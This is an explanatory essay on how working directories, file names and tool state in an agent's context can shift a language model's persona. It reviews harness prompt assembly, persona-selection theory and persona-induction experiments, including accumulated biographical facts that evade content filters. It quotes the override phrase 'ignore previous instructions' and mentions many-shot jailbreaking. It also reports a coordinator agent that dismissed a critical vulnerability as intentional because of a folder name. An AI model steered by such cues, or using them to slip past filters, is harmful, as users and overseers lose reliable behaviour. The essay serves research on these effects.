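# How file names, directories and tool state shape a language model's persona without instructions

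## What a model sees besides its instructions

A language model predicts how a text continues, one fragment (a token) at a time. When the model works as an agent, reading files and running commands on someone's behalf, other software writes most of the text it receives. Some of that text is instructions, and much of the rest describes where the model is working: the folder it starts in, the files there, the project's recent history, the tools it can call and the output of those tools. These details aren't instructions, but they may change how the model behaves, including the character it seems to speak and act as.

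At the start of a small repair job, a coding agent might receive something like the block below, which has common fields filled with made-up values.

Besides its instructions, a model may see details of the environment it is working in. For example, its context may show that the working directory is `/home/dana/ledger-api`, a git repository, on a Linux system with bash, and that the date is 2026-03-12 and the model is Claude Opus 4.6. It may also show that the current branch is `fix-rounding`, that `src/totals.py` has changed, and that the last commits were "Round half to even" and "Add March fixtures".

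Tools:           shell(command, workdir), read_file(path), web_search(query)

Output of ls:    README.md  fixtures/  old_do_not_use/  src/  tests/
Output of tests: 41 passed, 1 failed (tests/test_totals.py)
```

None of these lines is an instruction or a request. The request (say, to fix a rounding error) and the product's standing instructions arrive separately. But a person who read the block would guess that this is bookkeeping software, that Dana keeps dead code around, and that somebody has worked on this bug before, and a model can use the same hints.

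### How a harness assembles the context

The harness is the software around a model that assembles its context, runs its tools and returns the results. The context is everything the model receives at a given moment. The coding agent Claude Code is a harness, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* distinguishes it from the Claude model that does the reasoning.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles its prompt. The prompt starts with a system message, the tool definitions and model-specific instructions. Codex then adds a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions the user has configured, and a short block with the working directory and the shell (the program that runs typed commands). The user's request comes last. Each message has a role that sets how much weight the model should give it. From most to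 least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The block with the working directory has the user role, so a path on Dana's machine would reach the model under the same label as her request, even though she never typed the path.

The harness then runs in a loop. The model either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, Codex runs the command, appends the output and queries the model again with the full text, so each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. OpenAI chose this design to save computation, but it also keeps a name in the context once it has entered, at least until the harness condenses a long conversation into a summary. If the working directory changes partway through, Codex appends a second environment block without removing the first, so the context contains both paths.

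Claude Code works similarly. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) draws on accidentally leaked source code to describe the system prompt, the instructions that a harness sends before the conversation. Every session included environment information. The harness added a snapshot from git, the version-control program, only when the agent ran locally, inside a repository, with the git instructions switched on. The snapshot listed the branch, the user's name, the changed files and the recent commits. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a capture of the complete prompt from December 2025, has the directory, platform and date in the middle of long instructions about tone, security and tool use, and the git snapshot at the end.

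The location of these details changes between versions. According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, the working directory, platform, shell and operating system now appear in the conversation instead of the system prompt. By default, the system prompt still contains the path to the agent's memory folder, whose name derives from the repository's path on disk. A setting moves that path into the conversation too, but Anthropic warns that the model gives instructions slightly less weight when they appear in a user message. It is an open question whether this also applies to plain facts.

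One folder name can also turn up in several places. Anthropic gives many sessions a scratch folder for temporary files. On macOS and Linux, its path repeats the whole working directory with hyphens in place of the slashes, while Windows usually uses a meaningless 16-character code instead. HumanLayer's *System prompt additions* shows a prompt that lists the neighbouring repositories in a shared workspace, so the model sees the names of other projects while working on one. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, which documents an agent called Hermes, includes a sample of the agent's stored memory with the name and folder of a current project, so a path can remain in memory after the session that produced it.

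The user's words are a small part of the context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes an illustrative session with representative token counts. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, including 4,200 for the system prompt, 1,800 for the project's instruction file and 280 for environment information. The user's request adds 45. Four file reads then add 6,900 tokens, a text search 600 and a test run 1,200. So names and paths start out as a small part of the context and accumulate with every listing, search and error message.

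Hardly any of this is visible to the user. The startup material does not appear in the terminal, and a file read appears as a single line, so a user who wonders why an agent behaved oddly cannot find out just by scrolling up. Developers who build on Claude Code have a milder version of this problem, because the message stream their programs receive omits the notes that the harness inserts during a session. Anthropic recommends that they log the raw requests.

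Paths and tools can also change a model's behaviour indirectly, by causing new instructions to be loaded. A Claude Code project may contain rules with path patterns, and when the model reads a file under `src/api/`, the harness loads any rule that matches. The tool instructions in Claude Code's system prompt cover only the available tools, so adding a tool can also add instructions. In either case, the model may behave differently because of the new instructions and not because of the path or tool itself. Anyone who wants to measure the influence of the path or tool has to hold the instructions fixed.

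### Persona, training and context

A persona is the character a model speaks and acts as, including its traits, values and beliefs. It is distinct from the network, the trained mathematical function that produces the text. The same network can write as a patient tutor and later as a foul-tempered pirate without any change to it.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it by or about people of every temperament. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, for example by rewarding helpful answers, and gives it an assistant persona, the helpful default character that users normally meet.

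The text in a model's context also changes its output. In-context learning is when a model adapts to material in its context while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. For example, after a few pairs of English and French words, a model will supply the French for the next English word. A directory listing can affect a model only temporarily, through its context, although earlier training determines how the model responds to it.

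Implicit system context is everything the surrounding software shows the model other than instructions and descriptions of who it should be. It includes paths, file names and tool state. Tool state is the set of tools a model has, along with what it can learn about its situation from their outputs, errors and logs. A cue is a single feature of the context, such as one directory name, whose effect on behaviour is being studied. Persona induction means getting a model to act as a character through the contents of its context, without telling it to.

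Designers of agents often try to keep an agent's character separate from its surroundings. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal agents with one partition for the agent's stable identity and another for its current task. The partitions organise files and their contents, but the network still receives both kinds of text as a single sequence of tokens. Experiments are needed to find out whether the task text affects the agent's identity.

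### Four grades of context

Context can push a model towards a character more or less openly. We can distinguish four grades of openness by how much the model has to infer.

| Grade | Example | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Be blunt" in the system prompt | Compliance |
| Description of a character | A persona file that presents the agent as a blunt, impatient old detective | Behaviour that fits the description |
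| Facts that point to a character | Stored notes that the agent lodges in Baker Street, plays the violin and keeps bees | The identity of the character, and then the behaviour |
| Bare name or path | A working directory called `/home/dana/baker-street` | Any connection between the name and a character |

This section covers how facts and bare names influence a model's persona. Instructions and descriptions serve as comparisons, since they show how much the persona changes when someone openly asks for it. Much of the evidence concerns context richer than a file name, and a finding about a page of biographical facts does not carry over to a folder called `baker-street` without further argument.

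Character descriptions usually go in persona files, such as SOUL.md in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* reserves the file for tone, opinions, humour, brevity, boundaries and bluntness, and puts operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md. The harness normally inserts SOUL.md on every turn. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the site of a research group that runs such agents, notes that an agent does not choose to read the file, because the text is there before the model produces its first word. A developer can also have the harness swap it for an alternate persona, as OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains. In practice, persona files contain both instructions and descriptions. Much of the advice in OpenClaw's guide, such as "skip filler", is plain instruction, while the sample persona in the Hermes documentation describes an expert engineer who values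 correctness and clarity.

Project instruction files, commonly named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, function as instructions even though they sit in the repository next to the code. They hold conventions, build commands and notes on architecture. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* describes how Claude Code delivers them as a user message directly after the system prompt. The harness introduces CLAUDE.md with a line saying that these instructions override the model's default behaviour. An experiment that places such a file in a folder, whatever the folder is called, therefore tests the effect of instructions.

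A normal session contains several of the grades at once. The captured Claude Code prompt opens with a thin character description, which describes the model as an interactive tool for software engineering, and continues with pages of instructions. To influence the persona, a suggestive directory name has to compete with all of that text.

### The contrast with prompt injection

Prompt injection is the best-known way for a stray file to change an agent's behaviour. Anthropic defines it as hostile instructions placed in a file, web page or tool result to steer the model towards actions the user never requested. Defences therefore look for instructions and signs of an attack. Nous Research's Hermes checks project files for invisible characters, phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and attempts to extract passwords. If a file matches, Hermes gives the model a marker instead of the file.

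A folder called `baker-street` would pass any check for planted instructions, and it should, because the name contains no order and the person who chose it probably didn't mean to influence the model. An attacker could choose a name for its effect. That would be hostile, but it wouldn't be an injection in the usual sense, because the model would still have no command to recognise and refuse. A model that reliably ignores planted orders could therefore still be influenced by names.

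### Three questions and three views

The harness affects how well a model works. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the software company LangChain kept the model constant, improved only the harness configuration, and raised task completion on a benchmark of terminal work from 52.8% to 66.5%. But this result measures competence and reflects the whole configuration. It leaves open how facts and bare names affect a model's behaviour, how strong that effect is, and what reduces it.

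The nature of the effect is the most disputed of these. Suppose that a model writes code to break into a server more readily in a folder called `ctf-2026` than in one called `work`. (CTF stands for "capture the flag", a type of hacking competition.) At least three explanations are available:

- **The surroundings select a character.** On this view, which its proponents call the persona selection model, the network learned many characters in pretraining, and the folder's name makes a hacker more likely to be the one it plays.
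- **The surroundings are evidence about the task.** The same assistant concludes from the name that it is probably helping with a competition, where such code is legitimate, and indeed the captured Claude Code prompt tells it to assist with exactly these competitions.
- **The surroundings set off copied or trained habits.** The model continues the patterns of the files around it, or repeats a response that training attached to names of this kind, without any change of character or any judgement about the task.

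## The view that surroundings select a character

The case for this view starts from next-word prediction. People wrote most of the text in a pretraining corpus, and what comes next in a text depends on who is writing. A doctor and a seller of healing crystals will finish "The best thing for a fever is" differently. To predict both well, a network has to infer which one is more likely to be writing, and any earlier part of the text can help, including the spelling, the tone and perhaps the file name. Proponents of this view think that a model keeps making this inference when it works as an agent, so everything in its context is evidence about the speaker whose words come next.

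### Inferring who wrote a text

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting text sometimes infers a rough representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that this representation then influences what the model writes.

Andreas illustrated both claims with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author, whom the text did not identify. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them. The encyclopedia was incoherent, but 64% of the articles the network wrote were consistent with one of the two coherent types of author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal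 state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

Real text is messier, but Andreas pointed to a similar result from 2017. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit still tracked with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer was pleased, and setting that unit high or low controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

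*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports a comparable test on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The researchers trained a classifier on Alpaca's internal activity to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier did no better than chance on the fixed instruction that accompanied every question, but it improved as Alpaca processed more of the question and was most accurate at the end. Alpaca had not yet started its answer, so the signal probably came from the question's style or from a false assumption in it.

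In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, a pseudonymous writer called janus generalized the idea in the essay "Simulators". As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts in *janus simulators*, early writers on AI safety had spent the 2010s debating designs such as agents that pursue a goal by themselves, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's language model, was a different kind of system, a simulator, and called the things it produces simulacra. The essay compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both people with plans and rocks without any, but have no plans of their own. A language model can likewise produce a character with goals, or text with no character at all, depending on the text it starts from. On this view, the prompt sets the initial conditions and each new token updates them.

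Neither argument requires the evidence to be a statement about the author, but both are stronger for prose than for program output. Andreas noted in passing that some training text comes from automated processes that have no intentions to infer. A directory listing is partly of this kind, because a program prints it but people usually chose the names.

### What post-training changes

These arguments concern networks that have mainly learned to predict text, but a coding agent runs on a model that has also been post-trained. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how text prediction and post-training might fit together. They do not claim the idea is original and cite Andreas and janus among its sources.

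*The persona selection model* formally describes pretraining as teaching the network a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what an AI assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input with a response and acts as evidence, raising the weight of the hypotheses under which the assistant would have responded that way. Post-training thus selects and refines a persona, but it can also add new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining data knew Anthropic's format for calling tools, so the network learns during post-training that the assistant knows it.

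This account explains some odd results of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. After researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic bird names, it also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. A person who uses those bird names is more likely to be living at a time when there were 38 states, even though the names themselves don't imply that number.

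According to the formal statement, post-training still leaves a distribution over assistant personas, and information that arrives at runtime conditions it further. One example in the post is many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the context with invented exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests. These exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything. A file or directory name would act through the same mechanism, but its effect would be much weaker.

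*The Assistant Axis* provides some evidence for this account. It reports a direction in the internal activity of several models that measures how far a model is operating as its default assistant. Pushing the activity away from the assistant end made the models more likely to identify as something else. Marks and colleagues point out that the same direction exists in the corresponding models before post-training, where it seems to represent people with assistant-like traits. This would be hard to explain if post-training had built the assistant from nothing.

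Other evidence suggests that post-training does more than select a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished words of a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask a harmless question about dice, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. A pure predictor should have no preference, since the user is speaking and the coin is presumably fair. Across many variants of the test, the network was usually close to even before post-training. One explanation is that the assistant's traits affect every character the network produces. Another is that the network has acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains.

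Two of their other examples involve text that looks like part of a file. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" outside the usual chat format, it closed a quotation mark and continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file type that combines code and text, instead of writing a poem. In the second example, a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only `{prompt}`, the kind of placeholder that appears in program templates, and the model replied with the rest of a Python script. So a very short cue can displace the assistant, even in an ordinary chat. But no other character took its place in either example, and a model that simply continues familiar file formats would have done the same.

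### Names as labels in training data

A file name can be evidence about a speaker only if the network was trained on file names together with the text they belong to. We know some models were, because their developers deliberately attached the names.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters at Salesforce. They put a label, called a control code, in front of the training text to mark its source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. For a large collection of web pages, they also included each page's address. Users could then supply a label to make the model write in the style of that source. When given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream in it under the label "Horror" and a satisfied customer's review of a kitchen tool under "Reviews".

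Small details in a web address can change what a model writes. Keskar and colleagues made up several CNN links about a US president meeting a British prime minister, which differed only in the year. With 2007 in the link, the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair (who had left office that June). With 2014 it wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. Changing one folder in the address could also change the subject. Given a link to an interview with George Clooney, the model wrote about his acting career when the path contained `style` and about his political views when it contained `politics`.

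Keskar and colleagues also ran the inference in the other direction, from a text to its likely source. If c is a source and x a text, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

The model supplies the first factor on the right, the probability of the text given the source. The researchers set the second factor, the prior probability of the source, to the same value for every source, because the true proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. The results were sensitive to tiny changes in the text. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed the top source from a Reddit forum for simple explanations to one for unpopular opinions. The researchers did this calculation themselves from the model's probabilities, so it shows that the network's predictions contain information about the likely source, but does not prove that the network does anything similar internally.

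Code models had labels closer to what an agent sees. For *StarCoder* (2023), a model with 15.5 billion parameters, the developers put the repository name, the file name and the number of stars at the start of source files. Stars are bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. The developers sorted the star counts into five ranges, from zero to over a thousand, so that the model wouldn't rely on exact numbers. They included each label independently with a probability of 0.2, so that the model would also work without labels. About half of the files (1 − 0.8³, or 49%) therefore had at least one. The star count is the most suggestive label because it is evidence about the people behind the code. A model that learns how files with no stars differ from files with thousands may have learned a little about amateurs and professionals.

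*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also lists a special marker for the repository name. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a richer format, based on 74 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 140,000 well-maintained repositories. Each example gave the model the commit message, the project's README file, its directory structure and five related files, and the model had to predict which files changed and how. These examples totaled about 100 billion tokens.

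Ordinary web text also contains many names without special markers, for instance in tutorials and forum posts with pasted terminal output, so a model could learn to associate names with authors from it. But these models used labels to predict articles, reviews and code, which doesn't show whether a repository name changes how a chat model describes itself or what it values.

### Adding up the evidence

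Bayes' rule also gives a way to work out how strong a set of cues would have to be. It is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose there are two possibilities, that the speaker is the usual assistant or that it is some other character. The prior odds are the odds of the other character before the cues arrive. Each cue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the cue is if the other character is speaking than if the assistant is. If the cues are independent, then

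posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of cue 1 × ratio of cue 2 × … × ratio of cue n

Invented numbers can show how the sum behaves. In this example, post-training has left the other character with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and each cue has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Independent cues | Odds of the other character | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 to 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 1,000 | 2.6% |
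| 5 | 243 to 1,000 | 20% |
| 6 | 729 to 1,000 | 42% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 1,000 | 69% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 1,000 | 87% |

The first few cues barely change the probability, and then two or three more change the outcome. Every cue triples the odds, but the seventh changes the probability much more than the first because it arrives when the two possibilities are nearly balanced. On a graph, the probability follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. If the view is right, we should expect a model to seem unaffected by a suggestive context and then to change quite suddenly as the context grows.

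The calculation assumes that cues are independent, but cues from one project are not. Suppose a working directory is called `ctf-2026` and contains `exploit.py`, `flag.txt` and a README about a hacking competition. Once we know the directory's name, we expect the other files whoever is speaking, so they add little evidence and their ratios should be close to 1. If the first cue has a ratio of 3 and the next six have 1.2 each, the odds rise only to about 9 to 1,000, and the probability is 0.9% instead of 69%. Exact repetition adds no evidence, so if Claude Code shows the same folder name in the working directory and again in the path of the scratch folder, the name should count only once.

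A network might not make this correction. If it treats repeated names as new evidence, a long session full of paths could move it further than the evidence warrants. Whether networks do this is an empirical question that can't be settled with Bayes' rule.

### Personas induced by facts

The most direct evidence that a context can select a character comes from experiments with biographical facts. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled a model's context with questions and first-person answers about Adolf Hitler's life. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight chat model from Meta. One answer gave a birthplace in Austria near the German border, and others covered favourite music and daily habits. Each fact was harmless, and none was enough to identify him on its own.

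The researchers then varied the number of facts and asked two sets of five questions, each in a separate conversation and repeated 20 times. The first set covered identity, such as the model's name and its mother's name. The second set was unrelated to the facts and included a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the identity answers matched Hitler and to score the unrelated answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how acceptable their values were.

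With about six facts, Llama identified as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The identity curve was a sigmoid, as the odds calculation predicts. The researchers fitted it with an existing model in which evidence adds to the log odds. The match with the table above is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, since prior odds of 1 to a million and a ratio of 10 per fact would also reach even odds at six.

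The effect varied with the questions and the model. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which had little to do with anything distinctive about Hitler, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on Hitler's identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

One test used a date, a cue that agents regularly see. The machine in the Terminator films is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With a single example from the Terminator data and the year 1984, GPT-4.1 took on the evil version about 44% of the time, and with more examples the rate levelled off between 70% and 79%. Llama's rate rose more slowly, reaching about 30% with 32 examples. With the year 1995, both models took on the evil version only about 2% to 8% of the time. A year is as minimal a cue as a folder name, but here it only determined which of two versions of a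 character the model took on, and the other material already pointed to that character.

Berczi and colleagues also tried sets of German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names, all taken from earlier work on fine-tuning. Putting up to 90 examples in the context produced essentially no change of persona. They suggest that the facts have to point to one coherent character whom the pretraining data describes well. If so, a folder full of archaic bird names shouldn't make a model respond as if it were in the 19th century, even though fine-tuning on such names can.

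They also found that an arbitrary mark can switch a persona on. They mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged, ordinary assistant answers. When the final question had tags, the model almost always answered as Hitler, and otherwise it stayed closer to the normal assistant. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the pattern. This resembles conditional misalignment, except that the link between trigger and behaviour came from the context rather than from training. A folder name could in principle serve as the tag, but only if something else in the context had given it that meaning.

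In a later paper, Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the test to nine personas and thirteen models. The identity curve was again a sigmoid, crossing 50% between 3 and 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless figures with almost no misalignment, but when the facts described harmful figures, they expressed those figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. This is good evidence that the context selects a character, because if it only confused the models or weakened their training, the damage should have been similar whoever the facts described. Content filters flagged only 3% of the inputs with accumulated facts, compared with 24–33% for an equivalent direct instruction.

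Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, with 15 historical personas, five of which were generic types from a period. They gave the model up to 32 facts, and it again adopted the personas more as the number of facts rose. But the facts changed what the model said much more than its internal representation of what is true.

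There is also a dispute about whether these models are taking on a persona. A reader who tried to reproduce the first study put the questions and answers into the user's message. Llama often commented on them as an outside observer, and in one reply remarked that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of somebody. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a part. Berczi and colleagues said they had seen the same thing and called the effect "largely role-play". They argued that it still counts as taking on a persona, since many of the models also showed the character's typical behaviour. However, *Personascope*, a later paper by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, found that most induced personas changed a model's voice much more than its conduct on value-laden questions.

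### Answers to nonsense questions

*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) tested whether a persona can pass from one context to another through material that, unlike biographical facts, means nothing to a human reader. The model could answer only yes or no to questions like "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?"

In the first stage, a prompt gave the model either an aligned persona or one that gave bad advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport. The model answered some safety-related questions in character and then a series of nonsense questions, and Radmard recorded how strongly it leaned towards yes or no on each nonsense question. These leanings differed enough to identify which persona the model had been given. In the second stage, Radmard chose the nonsense questions that best separated the two personas, paired each with the answer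 that one persona favoured, and placed the list in a new context with no persona prompt. Radmard then measured how probable the model found a set of prewritten good and bad answers to safety questions, and compared this with the results when the same list had random yes and no answers.

In most cases the fresh model leaned towards the persona that had produced the answers. In Mistral Small 24B the effect appeared in every category of advice and spread between categories. Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent, and its financial advice hardly changed. As *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* notes, the questions were identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from the answers.

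The experiment suggests that cues can carry information about a persona without any meaning a person would notice, which makes it harder to tell whether a set of file names is neutral by reading them. But Radmard had to select the most revealing questions and measure small changes in probability to see the effect, and did not show that the model's freely written advice got worse. When Radmard removed the persona prompt before the nonsense questions but left the dangerous advice in place, Mistral's answers unexpectedly pushed the fresh model in the opposite direction. Radmard tentatively suggests that Mistral had become defensive because nothing in the context explained the dangerous advice.

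### The terminal simulations of 2024

Long before these experiments, hobbyists had noticed that simulating a computer could bring out unusual characters in a language model. In March 2024 Nous Research released Worldsim, in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus played the command line of a machine that simulated worlds. Users typed commands, and the model invented the files, programs and inhabitants. That year the artist Andy Ayrey also started Infinite Backrooms, which connected two copies of Claude 3 Opus through an imaginary terminal and published their conversations. The conversations often became mystical or surreal, very unlike the model's normal manner.

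These projects can't show that a terminal and some evocative file names are enough to bring out another persona, though people sometimes take them as proof. Their prompts combined invented directories, whose names hinted at hidden knowledge, with instructions telling the model that it was in the mood for a command line and that a human was addressing a simulator directly. Nobody ran the same instructions with dull file names, or the same file names without the instructions.

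### From facts to file names

The obvious objection to applying this to a working directory is that a path contains much less information than facts about a person. Six facts about someone's birthplace, family, tastes and habits leave very few candidates. A folder called `baker-street` might equally belong to a Sherlock Holmes fan or hold an estate agent's listings, so its likelihood ratio for Holmes could be barely above 1. If each name had a ratio of 1.5 and the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, it would take about 17 independent names to reach even odds, and few projects contain that many hints at the same character.

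The biographical facts also had a better position in the context because they were first-person answers, whereas a path describes a machine. A working agent's context is full of competing evidence, and Berczi and colleagues found that ordinary assistant answers slowed the change of persona. None of the experiments on induced personas tested a path or a file name by itself.

A defender of the view can reply that a name might select between slightly different versions of the assistant, such as a careful one and a hasty one. The prior odds between these versions could be much closer than those between the assistant and a famous detective. If the odds of the hasty version start at 1 to 4, a single cue with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises its probability from 20% to 43%.

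For bare names, the most plausible version of the view is that they cause small shifts of this kind, which are also the hardest to test. If an assistant works hastily in a folder called `scratch`, the name may have changed its character, or the same character may have inferred that nobody will keep the work.

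## The view that surroundings are evidence about the task

The second account explains a case like the `scratch` folder without assuming that the assistant's character changes. A name changes what the model infers about the job, and the same assistant then does what it would do on any job of that kind. Similarly, a decorator might cover the floor in a finished flat but not in a building due for demolition, without any change of character.

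A persona includes beliefs, so this account needs a distinction. A character takes its general convictions from one job to the next, whereas a conclusion about the present job ends with the job. On this account names change only the conclusion. In symbols,

P(action | context) = Σ P(action | task) × P(task | context)

where the sum runs over the tasks the model might be doing. The first factor is how often this assistant takes the action when it knows the task, and it reflects the assistant's character. The context changes only the second factor.

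Suppose an assistant writes tests 90% of the time when it expects people to keep the code and 30% when it expects them to throw it away. If it puts the probability of throwaway work at 20%, it writes tests 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). If the name `scratch` raises that probability to 70%, the rate falls to 48%. Someone who only counted tests would think the assistant had become careless.

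### Why an agent should read its surroundings

Requests leave out most of what a worker needs to know. "Fix the rounding error" doesn't specify whether the numbers are money or temperatures, which style the project follows, or whether other programs depend on the old behaviour. An agent can find these answers in the folder. Asking the user for all of them would be tiresome, and ignoring them would often mean doing the wrong job. Programmers choose names like `old_do_not_use` so that the next person will draw a conclusion from them.

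If training rewards a model for finishing tasks correctly, it should also reward the model for using file and directory names as evidence about the task. An agent that ignored these names would then do its work less well.

### An experiment with function names

An experiment from June 2026 tested whether names alone can change what agents build. AE Studio credits it to Eicher and Irgolic of Antimemetic AI in notes for a research programme. They had coding agents build a document management API (a set of functions that other programs can call) and then extend it twice. The conditions differed only in the prefix on the names of the four initial functions: `secure_`, `safe_`, `energetic_`, `lazy_`, `unsafe_` or a control. The prompts for the two extensions were identical across conditions and contained no prefix. A fresh agent carried out each step and knew nothing of the earlier steps except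 their code. Each of the six conditions had three runs of three steps, for a total of 54 tasks.

The task description didn't mention logging in, but in all three `secure_` runs the agent added password fields and hashed the passwords with bcrypt, a common method for replacing a password with a scrambled string that is very hard to reverse. It didn't do this in any of the other 15 runs. The `secure_` code was also far more defensive in places unrelated to passwords.

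With the `safe_` prefix, the agents invented a hierarchy of custom error types. With `energetic_`, they wrote asynchronous workers, which run in the background while the program does something else, and used many more decorators, which are short annotations that wrap a function in extra behaviour. Agents also added the prefixes to new names unprompted. For example, one that saw `secure_create_user` came up with `secure_upload_document`. They generally didn't carry the prefix into new, structurally separate parts of a project, but they did with `energetic_` in two of its three runs. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a piece of code, stayed about the same.

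Although these were only names, they were closer to the request than a directory path is, because someone who wants a function called `secure_create_user` has nearly asked for security. The later agents had no such request, but they could see any security features the first agent had written, so their behaviour may have depended on the code as much as on the names.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, asked both agents to build the same web app, including logins, and left the security details open. According to a summary by Amplifying, which published the study, Claude Code installed bcrypt, while Codex used a different hashing method, PBKDF2. So the choice of bcrypt in the `secure_` runs may just reflect an agent's usual habit, and the more interesting effect of the prefix is that the agents added passwords at all. Amplifying also found that these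 agents build what someone asks for and then stop. If that holds generally, the agents in the `secure_` runs probably treated the name as part of the request.

The idea for the experiment came from a pilot study in which Eicher and Irgolic compared the names in earlier versions of several projects with those in the latest version. In Gas Town, a project written by agents, the similarity jumped from 8% to 81% in a single commit. OpenClaw's vocabulary changed by less than 1% over 600,000 lines of code. In projects written by people, the similarity rose roughly in a straight line. The projects also differed in age and number of contributors, so the contrast may have other causes. But if agents do settle on names this early, the first few names in a project could affect every agent that works on it later.

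### How much three runs per prefix can show

Suppose the prefixes do nothing, and three of the 18 runs would have used bcrypt anyway. The number of ways to choose three runs from 18 is

(18 × 17 × 16) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 816

Only one of the 816 ways to choose three runs from 18 consists of the three `secure_` runs, so the chance of the observed split is about 0.12%. The calculation uses 18 runs instead of 54 tasks because the three tasks in a run share a codebase and aren't independent.

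This figure overstates the case, because it holds only if the researchers decided to count bcrypt before they saw any code. They probably noticed it afterwards, since the task had nothing to do with passwords. A codebase has many features that someone could count, and one of them may match a prefix by chance. If a perfect match with any of the six conditions would have seemed striking, the chance of one is 6 in 816, or 1 in 136, for a single feature that appears in exactly three runs. With seven such features, all independent, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 5%, and with 20 it is about 14%.

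That correction may be too strict, because password hashing is obviously related to the word "secure" and a match with `lazy_` would not have seemed notable. If only matches with `secure_` count, it takes about 42 features to reach 5%. The fair figure depends on how many features the researchers would have found worth reporting.

The small number of runs also leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. With three successes in three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 29% to 100%. With none in 15, it is 0% to 22%. For `safe_` alone, none in three is compatible with a true rate as high as 71%, so we can't conclude that `safe_` doesn't lead to password hashing. The prefix `secure_` probably had an effect, but measuring it would require repeating the experiment with more runs and a list of features fixed in advance.

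### A folder called vulnfactory

In the function-name experiment, readers have to guess the agents' reasons from their code, but Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design* describes an agent that wrote its reasons down. The company, which sells security software, was testing a pipeline of AI agents on code with a known server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. Several agents reviewed the code, a coordinator assessed their findings, and another agent was supposed to repair the code.

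All three security reviewers independently rated the flaw critical and described a concrete attack, but the pipeline didn't fix it. In its reasoning, the coordinator had called the flaw "intentional per the spec and per the research purpose of the repository". The working path began with `/repo-staging/vulnfactory/`, named after Contrast Security's internal project on vulnerabilities that agents create. The company concluded that this name had led the coordinator to treat the flaw as study material. After the company replaced `vulnfactory` with `work`, later runs applied the reviewers' findings.

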